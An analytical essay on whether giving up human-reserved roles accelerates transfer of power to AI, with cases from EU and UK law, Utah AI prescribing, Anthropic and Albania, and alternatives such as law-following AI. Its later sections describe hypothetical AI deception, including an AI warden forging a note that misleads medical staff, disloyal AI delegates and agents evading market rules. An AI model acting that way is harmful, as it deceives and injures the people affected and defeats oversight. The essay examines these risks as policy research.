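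## Whether giving up resistance speeds the transfer to AI

When a society stops insisting on humans in one role, replacing them in others may become easier. This converse claim, which accompanies the six premises, describes a loop. A government or profession relaxes a rule, and an institution automates the function that the rule protected, then cuts the staff and their budget. Reversing the change would then be expensive because it would require hiring and training a new team. Fewer people now have a personal interest in resisting, so the next rule is easier to relax.

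How much the loop matters depends on how strongly it feeds itself. Suppose lawmakers relax the rules on ten roles, and each relaxed rule leads on average to *k* more. The eventual total is

10 × (1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = 10 / (1 − *k*)

If *k* is 0.2, the ten relaxations become 12.5, so the feedback is weak. If *k* is 0.8, they become 50. If it is 1 or more, the process continues until no reserved roles are left. If losing one role provokes a backlash that saves others, *k* is negative, and at −0.25 the ten relaxations become eight.

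Because *k* is a product, one small factor is enough to keep it small. Suppose institutions automate 80% of the functions that lose protection, the staff leave in half of those cases, and each such departure leads to an average of 0.5 further relaxations. Then *k* is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.2. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

### Which links have evidence

Relaxing a rule can lead to automation or job cuts when the rule was the main obstacle. For example, American railways had not needed firemen on diesel locomotives for decades, and they cut the jobs once arbitrators let them.

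The evidence that automation reduces staff is mixed. American banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines, but the number of tellers did not fall for decades. The economist James Bessen found that the average city branch went from needing 20 tellers to about 13, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Teller numbers fell later, after customers began banking online.

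Going back can be expensive, as it was for Fogbank, but it isn't always. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered, and the company started recruiting people again. Most Dutch voters were using voting machines by 2006, but within two years of campaigners showing on television that they could tamper with one, the government had decided to return to paper ballots. Almost anyone can learn to count ballots or answer customers' questions fairly quickly, but hardly anyone knew how to make Fogbank.

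The last link has the weakest support. Containers eliminated many dockworkers' jobs after 1960, but the remaining workers could still close every major port on the East Coast in 2024. A smaller group can resist as effectively as a large one if the institution still can't operate without it. Lift operators didn't keep this power, because buildings with automatic lifts no longer needed any of them.

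### Looser law in Europe and Britain

Europe has so far relaxed its AI rules mainly by delaying them. The AI Omnibus, a regulation amending the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postpones the duties on many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these systems. Developers therefore have 16 more months before they must build in the human veto that Article 14 requires.

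The effects could last longer than that. Article 111 of the AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. A company that installs recruitment software in 2027 might be able to keep using it for years without meeting the oversight requirement. This is the clearest way the delay could start the loop, because systems installed during a temporary relaxation could stay exempt after it ends.

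But nobody has yet shown that the delay is making companies automate more, and its causes don't fit the loop very well. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, which could lead even supporters of a rule to postpone it. The Omnibus also bans some additional uses of AI, and the National Law Review warns organisations against treating it as a general pause.

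A more direct attempt to weaken human review has met resistance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that software makes alone. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would weaken a prohibition that has limited exceptions. The proposal would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

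Member states then began to retreat from the idea. In February, the presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate, circulated a revised draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (Council of the EU, 2026). According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft compromise appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. The matter was still open in the summer, when the Council postponed a vote on the wider package planned for 29 June because governments disagreed about its content (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

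In the same legislative programme, the EU delayed one set of rules on human oversight while its governments moved to protect another, Article 22. If each relaxation made the next much easier, Article 22 should have been easy to relax.

Britain went further on 5 February 2026, when it replaced its own version of Article 22. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* calls this the most material divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". According to the legal publisher Chambers, the restriction now applies only to significant decisions that rely at least partly on special category data, such as information about someone's health or religion. For other decisions, a company can let software decide as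 long as people can find out about the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention.

Part of the British law is stricter than what it replaced. It counts a decision as solely automated if no human was *meaningfully* involved, so a company can't avoid the safeguards by having someone click "approve". The old law gave companies a reason to employ that person, and the new one mostly removes it. If a lender now dismisses reviewers who never changed a decision, the process will involve fewer people, but software was already making those decisions. The lender would lose whatever skill and leverage the reviewers had, which may have been very little.

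In some states, legal resistance to automation grew while AI was improving quickly. Illinois reserved therapy for humans in 2025, and California and Colorado adopted new rules on automated decisions in 2026.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has relaxed its prescribing rules twice in nine months. In January 2026 the state began a programme with the AI company Doctronic, whose AI can renew prescriptions that a doctor originally wrote. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. The programme covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

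According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI may act alone, and the company then reviews about 10% of later renewals for safety. If patients requested 10,000 renewals in one class, doctors would check 250 and reviewers about 975, so nearly nine in ten would reach the pharmacy without a human check.

In October the state extended AI prescribing from renewals to new prescriptions. A pilot with another company, Nolla Health, lets an AI choose from a short list of topical acne treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

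Five hundred patients are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI made a serious error with one in every 1,000 patients on average, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500. That may be acceptable for skin creams, which rarely do much harm, but the same thresholds would be much less reassuring for drugs that can kill someone.

We would expect the loop to produce the expansion from renewals to new prescriptions, but a careful regulator would also allow it after a low-risk trial went well. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to see how Utah responds to bad results, or whether it starts approving riskier drugs without good results.

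The later links in the chain have not appeared so far. There is no sign that clinics have dismissed doctors because of either pilot, and prescribing acne cream is a small part of any doctor's practice. Going back should also be fairly easy, because the permission to prescribe without a doctor lapses if the state does nothing. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a term of 12 months, and Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) reports that the Nolla pilot lasts one year. Most relaxed rules, by contrast, stay relaxed unless someone wins a political fight to restore them.

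The pilots may still make it harder to return to doctors later by creating supporters of automation. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, and patients who get used to that price will not want to pay for an appointment again. Its co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that Americans' failure to take their medication as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year. A company that can credibly claim to prevent even a small share of those deaths will be a strong opponent of anyone who wants to bring doctors back. Gaining these supporters may matter more than losing people with an interest in resisting, because patients far outnumber doctors.

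### AI companies that automate their own work

No law or licence has reserved programming for humans, so AI companies show how quickly work can pass to AI when hardly anyone insists on keeping it. Anthropic disclosed that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026 in the filing for its stock-market listing, which LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) discusses. The company also says it is close to a threshold of drastically faster progress, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

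Writing code is only part of AI research and development, and Anthropic has tried to measure the rest. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company estimated Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Both estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

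Neither figure measures how much influence the engineers have lost. The Decoder, a technology news site, mentions an Anthropic employee who had written no code for about five months, but also the company's warning that counting lines of code overstates productivity gains. Someone who decides what to build and lets Claude write it may have more influence over the product than before. But the thousands of Google employees who objected to Project Maven mattered to Google partly because it needed them. A company whose AI led most of its research could do without many more of its objectors.

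Anthropic also provides evidence that automating some work can increase the gain from dropping human review, even if no one loses their job. Human review of code has become a bottleneck there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, an article on the company's June report. Suppose a project used to take 80 hours of writing and 20 hours of review. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours, and review accounts for 71% of them instead of 20%. Dropping the review would then make the project 3.5 times as fast, compared with 1.25 times before.

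Automating one task can therefore increase the pressure to automate the next, even if just as many people want to resist. Insurers, courts and armies could face the same problem. A commander who waits ten minutes for an analyst's report will hardly notice a one-minute legal check, but the check will seem slow once AI produces the report in two seconds.

Competition adds to this pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as showing that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The company has also said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. These positions are consistent if Anthropic thinks a pause would work only when its rivals also stop, but they mean that its own staff's reluctance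 would probably not be enough to keep humans in charge of the research.

### Albania's AI minister

Governments have so far been slower to hand over important functions, and announcements that they have done so can be misleading. In September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. It would assess every bid for a government contract and help make tenders "100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). But the decree appointing the government made Rama himself responsible for Diella (Tirana Times, 2025).

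Nearly a year later, Diella had not started assessing bids. It began as a chatbot in January 2025. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that it would "eventually" help evaluate tenders, but the government had not fully explained how. Prosecutors had meanwhile accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group, although the accusations did not cover Diella's own development.

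The plans have since become more concrete and more modest. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a release from the government's Media and Information Agency, includes a speech in which Rama said Albania was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. Diella would collect a company's details from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to gather the paperwork. It would also help draft specifications and examine bids. The release says people will still make the decisions.

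The timetable is unclear. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year, probably 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. But the October 2026 headline of *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj*, from the Albanian broadcaster Abc News, announced that the use of AI would begin that autumn.

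Albania has given an AI the title of minister, but people still do the work, so little power has passed to AI. Like the firemen on diesel locomotives, Diella has a post without a task. If Diella starts to evaluate bids, the people who maintain it and the prime minister who answers for it could gain power at the expense of the officials who now sit on evaluation committees. That would seriously weaken checks on the government, even with humans in control of the system throughout.

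Rama also cited progress made without AI. By the government's figures, the share of procurement procedures without open competition fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year. This weakens the claim that only an incorruptible machine can rid tenders of corruption, though a contract can be open to competition and still be awarded through favoritism.

### Whether AI would take over anyway

Better and cheaper AI could explain most of these changes without any feedback loop. It gives companies a reason to automate and lawmakers a reason to relax the rules, so automation would tend to increase after the rules were relaxed even if the rules made no difference. Utah approved AI prescriptions after companies had built systems that could plausibly write them. No state was likely to approve them in 2015, whatever its doctors thought.

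AI capability has changed much faster than law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. In 2024, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time. Fifteen months later they had all but solved the test, without any legislature having to relax a rule.

AI has moved quickly into programming, where it faced no legal obstacles, and slowly into medicine, where licensing rules are strict. The rules may explain part of this difference, but even without them hospitals would probably have adopted AI later than software companies did, because programming is easier to automate. A computer can test code within seconds, and a failed test hurts nobody, while a patient may take months to respond to treatment.

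Rules that reserve jobs for humans seem to matter most after AI becomes good enough to do a job but before the advantages of using it become overwhelming. Repealing a rule earlier changes little because nobody can automate the role yet. Once the advantages are overwhelming, companies may evade the rule or pay to get rid of it. Advocates of reserved roles who worry about every small exemption may therefore waste effort on some roles and act too late on others.

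Automation can also proceed without anyone losing much power. Lift operators lost their leverage, but passengers and tenants gained convenience, and nobody gained control over passengers or tenants. A doctor in Utah who stops prescribing acne creams can still refuse to prescribe opioids. Even if giving up resistance in such cases greatly sped up the transfer of other roles to AI, it would do little harm unless the transfer reached roles such as soldiers or judges. It might not reach them, because people resist replacing judges for reasons that have nothing to do with prescriptions.

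### Why the available measures can't settle it

Labour's share of income is the most obvious figure to watch, since a fall suggests that the economy depends less on people's work. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits have fallen from a peak of about 58% of gross domestic income around 1970 to roughly 50% now.

This large fall doesn't show that AI is replacing people. Most of it happened before companies had much AI to use. The figure also leaves out the earnings of the self-employed and counts depreciation as part of total income. Data-centre chips last only a few years, so they add a lot of depreciation, which lowers labour's share without making any worker less necessary.

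Workers can also get richer while their share of income falls, as in Restrepo's model. Whether they have lost influence depends on what would happen if they stopped working, and their share of income doesn't measure that.

Resistance would have too small an effect to see in a national figure. Suppose reserved roles preserved 100,000 American jobs that each pay $80,000 a year. Their wages would total $8 billion in an economy of roughly $32 trillion, or 0.025 percentage points of labour's share. An ordinary change in profits or oil prices would hide an effect of that size, even if some of those 100,000 people were the judges and officers whose refusal could stop a coup.

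Comparing Britain with the EU offers a better test. Both had much the same restriction on automated decisions until Britain relaxed its rule in February 2026, and similar AI was on sale in both. Suppose software alone made 40% of loan decisions in each before the change, and a year later made 55% in Britain and 50% in the EU. Britain would probably have seen roughly the same ten-point rise as the EU without the change, so its extra five points would be a rough estimate of the effect of relaxing the rule.

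Even this would test only the first link. Researchers would then have to follow the British lenders for several years to see whether the lenders dismissed their loan officers and could still assess loans by hand, and whether fewer people opposed the next change in the law. They would also need to account for differences in interest rates and lending rules, and exclude reviewers who had just been clicking "approve". The EU's delay gives researchers a second opportunity. They can record how often people overrule high-risk systems until December 2027, when the duty to let people do so takes effect.

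## Other ways to keep human influence

Keeping people in their roles may slow the transfer of work to AI, but people might also keep their influence in other ways. They could own the AI systems, control them through elections, have AI delegates act for them, or build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. If one of these protected people as well as reserved roles do and with fewer drawbacks, premise 6 would be false. People would then have little reason to accept the injuries and missed cancers that reserved roles can cause.

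### Owning the machines

If wages disappear, people could live on the returns from AI companies instead. A government might put shares in a national fund and pay every citizen a dividend, or tax AI profits and share out the money. Nobody would have to do work that a machine does better, and everyone would benefit, whereas a licensing rule mainly protects licence holders. If the main worry is poverty, sharing the returns is a much better policy than reserving jobs.

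Owning capital may do less to preserve influence. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Millidge compares future human owners with Europe's landed aristocracy. When the Industrial Revolution began, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, in many countries peacefully. The new fortunes came from factories and railways, which landowners understood poorly, and most of the growth went to new firms that existing investors didn't own. Shareholders also struggle to control managers who know the business better than they do. If AI systems ran most companies, the managers would be faster and better informed than any human shareholder.

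Millidge adds that people's share of wealth could shrink even while they got richer. Suppose AI systems can build up wealth of their own, and a fraction *ℓ* of human owners' share leaks to them in each round of investment. After *n* rounds, people own a share of

(1 − *ℓ*)^*n*

If 1% leaks each time, people own half of everything after 69 rounds. If 10% leaks, they own less than half after seven.

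Wealth can pass from people to AI systems only if those systems can own things, which the law generally doesn't allow. The aristocrats lost ground to other people, who could own property. Kulveit and colleagues include limits on AI ownership among their remedies, and an effective ban would prevent most of this transfer. But it wouldn't give shareholders any more control over AI managers.

Commenters on the online forum LessWrong raised other objections to the essay. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, but another replied that this ignores the families that lost everything. A third argued that people would probably keep most of their capital if they had AI systems that were both loyal and competitive. On this view, the aristocrats would have done far better if a proportionate share of the industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them.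 This is a good answer to the problem of managers, but it assumes that someone has solved the technical problem of alignment.

Even then, broad ownership might not last. *Capital in the 22nd Century* notes that rich people's capital tends to grow faster than poor people's, because the rich save more and large funds can hire better managers. A government would therefore have to keep redistributing wealth, which creates a different problem.

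### The shifted burden

Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution can protect people from the economy by making them more dependent on the state. A government that taxes its citizens' work needs them to be productive and reasonably cooperative. If it taxes AI profits and pays its citizens instead, they depend on it for income and it no longer needs their work or cooperation. People then rely on the state to make the economy serve them, when the state has less reason to do so.

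Suppose a former machinist lives on $40,000 a year from a tax on AI profits. Going on strike in her old job would have reduced her employer's output and the government's tax revenue. If she joins a protest now, the government can stop her payments and save $40,000.

Alaska shows on a small scale how easily a government can cut such payments. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised full dividends, but the legislature kept paying less than the old formula required.

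Autocracies have weaker safeguards. Eibl and Hertog found that credible threats of revolt led most Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to build welfare states. Drago and Laine, who discuss this research in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), doubt that such a bargain would last once AI could do most work. A regime can return to repression when the threat passes, and surveillance and cheap drones could make a revolt much less threatening.

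The objection is weaker if people own their shares directly, since a government would then have to confiscate property instead of cutting a payment. It is also weaker in a well-run democracy. But both protections depend on courts and officials who follow the law. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden finds it hard to say how far other countries could copy Norway's handling of its oil money, because Norway already had an effective bureaucracy and little corruption. A national fund might work as well in a country with similar institutions, but it wouldn't create those institutions in a badly governed country.

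### Keeping people economically necessary

Drago and Laine want to keep institutions dependent on people. They call it the "intelligence curse" when governments and companies earn their money from AI and so lose their reason to invest in people. They propose to build defences against AI-enabled disasters, so that governments have less excuse to centralise control of AI; to spread AI tools that make people more productive; and to strengthen democracy.

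The tools would assist people instead of replacing them. For example, a small manufacturer might train a model on what its staff know about local customers and materials, and the staff would then direct the model. The company would employ people because it did better with them, which is why companies needed people originally. Their jobs would therefore not depend on a law that a legislature could repeal.

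The main weakness is that a tool which needs a human operator this year may not need one next year. Drago and Laine accept that this approach won't work forever, but in 2025 they expected it to last at least a few years. They cited a trend suggesting that AI would take almost seven years to complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability, though they thought breakthroughs would very probably speed this up. Such estimates depend heavily on the pace of progress. Suppose AI can complete one-hour tasks. The length of task it can complete would have to double between seven and eight times to reach a working month, or about 170 hours. That would take just over four years if the length doubles every seven months, but about two and a half years if it doubles every four. Drago and Laine expect vaguer work that depends on context to take AI longer than software, but their plan could still stop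 working soon.

### Stronger democratic control

Elections give people influence whether or not anyone needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues call for faster and more representative democratic processes. Drago and Laine recommend campaign finance reform. They also recommend faster courts and legislatures, because a government using AI could otherwise act long before anyone could stop it. AI could also help politicians understand voters, for instance by summarising thousands of detailed comments on a bill instead of counting answers to a yes-or-no poll.

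These reforms are cheap and do not require keeping surgeons or lorry drivers in their jobs. They would also let voters correct mistakes in any other policy, including a badly designed national fund or a pointless licensing rule.

Voting reforms only matter if the loser of an election leaves office. Drago and Laine draw on a 2024 paper, *Anarchy as Architect*, to suggest that military technology affects whether ordinary people have power. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power became less concentrated. An army of machines could concentrate it again. This account greatly simplifies a long period, and plenty of societies with iron weapons were tyrannies, but it gives a reason to think voting reforms may be less effective without human soldiers.

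Faster democracy could also be harmful even without a tyrant. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture. If AI wrote most of what people read and nudged them towards an extreme idea, a country with weekly referendums might adopt it before people had time to reconsider.

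### AI delegates

Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with institutions that also use AI. Few people have time to read a 2,000-page planning proposal, but a delegate could read it overnight and object on its user's behalf. Thousands of delegates could also work together. The people who received false Robodebt letters mostly had to challenge them alone. Delegates might have compared the letters and found the faulty formula within days.

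An AI delegate can argue well, but it has bargaining power only if its user does. For example, an insurer that loses nothing by ignoring a patient can ignore her delegate too. The patient may also stop paying attention and approve whatever the delegate proposes, leaving her with only nominal oversight of it.

The delegate might also serve the company that built it. A travel assistant could steer its user to hotels that pay commission, and a political one could subtly favour parties that want to regulate AI less. The law could help. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that participants at the workshop, held in Cambridge, overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. If courts or legislators imposed those duties on AI companies, users could sue over a disloyal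 delegate, but they would first have to notice the disloyalty.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that would be loyal to the people they work for but would refuse to break the law for them. This is closer to a replacement for the human official who can refuse an order. The requirement would apply particularly in government and cover core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The paper calls an agent without such limits an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it could get its boss into trouble.

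In their prison example, a prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to save his sight. To punish him for being rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's sight. He can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, but not an AI warden, because the relevant statute applies only to a "person". He also can't sue the medical staff, because the AI deceived them, and in some states he can't sue the state either. An AI that refused to forge the note would have prevented the injury.

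The main advantage of this approach is that it prevents abuses in advance, which matters because the threat of prison does not deter software. Participants in the Cambridge workshop disagreed about whether lawsuits would restrain private companies that use AI agents, but according to Lawfare, few disputed that the threat of liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human staff. The approach would also allow faster public services. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that a diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce is a significant safeguard against tyranny, but they are sceptical of banning AI agents from government, partly because governments may need AI to supervise other AI.

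One difficulty is deciding what the law requires. Workshop participants asked whether an AI should follow a statute's literal words or its purpose, and warned that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for humans can miss harms that arise only from AI's speed or scale. For example, large numbers of AI agents might learn to get around rules against manipulating financial markets.

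A bigger problem is that rulers can change the law. If a legislature gave the president power to detain critics and the courts upheld it, a law-following AI would help detain them, while some police officers might refuse. Law-following AI is therefore a better safeguard against a coup than against a government that takes away people's rights legally.

The safeguard also has to work, and outsiders have to be able to check that it does. Lawfare's report says that developers don't yet know how to make AI reliably do what its users intend, and in experiments some models have refused wrongful orders much more often than others. A government that trains its own models could also remove the safeguard. O'Keefe and colleagues would bar AI agents from certain government roles unless they were shown to follow the law. But someone independent of the government would have to test the agents and be able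 to block them, and that job would itself be a powerful role reserved for a human.

The public may not insist on such tests. The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) concludes that this prediction has not come true.

### How the alternatives compare with reserved roles

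The judgments in this table are rough, and a lot depends on how well a government designs each policy.

| | Does it survive a hostile state? | Does it need human skill? | What does it cost? | How soon could it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved roles | Partly, if enough people in powerful roles refuse together | Yes, and people must keep practising | A lot where machines do the job better | Now, where rules already exist |
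| Shared ownership and redistribution | No, because the state can stop payments or seize shares | Very little | High taxes, though most of the money goes back to people | Within a few years |
| Stronger democracy | No, unless officials and soldiers enforce the result | Some, because voters and legislators must understand the choices | Little | From months to decades, depending on the reform |
| AI delegates | No, though they may help people organise | Little, but users must be able to judge them | Little per person | Partly now, but later for ones people can trust |
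| Law-following AI | Only if the state can't retrain or replace it | Little in daily use, a lot for testing | Little, apart from mistaken refusals | Unknown for AI that outsiders can verify |

Shared ownership, stronger democracy and delegates all depend on the state continuing to obey its own rules. It does so partly because soldiers and officials might refuse unlawful orders, so these policies can't fully replace human roles in the army and the courts. Law-following AI might eventually replace those roles, but it would be reckless to rely on it before outsiders can verify that it follows the law.

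Premise 6 is much weaker for ordinary jobs. A taxi driver has little power over the state, so a dividend would protect her income at least as well as a rule requiring human drivers, and passengers would get safer cars. Reserving a very large number of ordinary jobs might preserve some of the general need for workers, which a dividend doesn't replace. But that would be extremely expensive, and the workers would depend on the state to keep reserving their jobs, much as people living on a dividend depend on it to keep paying.

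### Whether reserved roles buy time or distract

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, but think they could be important steps towards more lasting solutions. A delay is useful because the other protections are easier to win while institutions still need people. American dockworkers won their container royalties while they could still close the ports. Workers who ask for a share of AI profits after AI has replaced them will have to rely on votes and goodwill. Drago and Laine warn that automation within a single election cycle might leave too little time for a political response.

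Reserved roles can also directly support some of the alternatives. Millidge recommends requiring a human in the loop because this makes it less profitable to develop fully autonomous AI agents, the kind that could take ownership away from people.

Reserving roles for humans can distract from other ways to keep human influence. Legislators have limited time, and banning AI therapists is easier than setting up a national fund or an independent body to test government AI. A profession that has secured its own jobs also has less reason to campaign for protections that would help everyone else. Nominal human oversight is the most likely to distract, because the public may believe humans are still in charge and see no need for other protections.

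Lawmakers could make a delay more useful by pairing a role reserved for humans with work on its replacement. For example, they could let only humans command armed police until independent testers had shown that AI systems refused unlawful orders more reliably than officers do. The same law could fund the testers. People who oppose armed machines on principle would reject any such test. Letting the government appoint the testers would also be risky, because a government that wanted obedient police could choose testers who would approve AI systems that follow unlawful orders.
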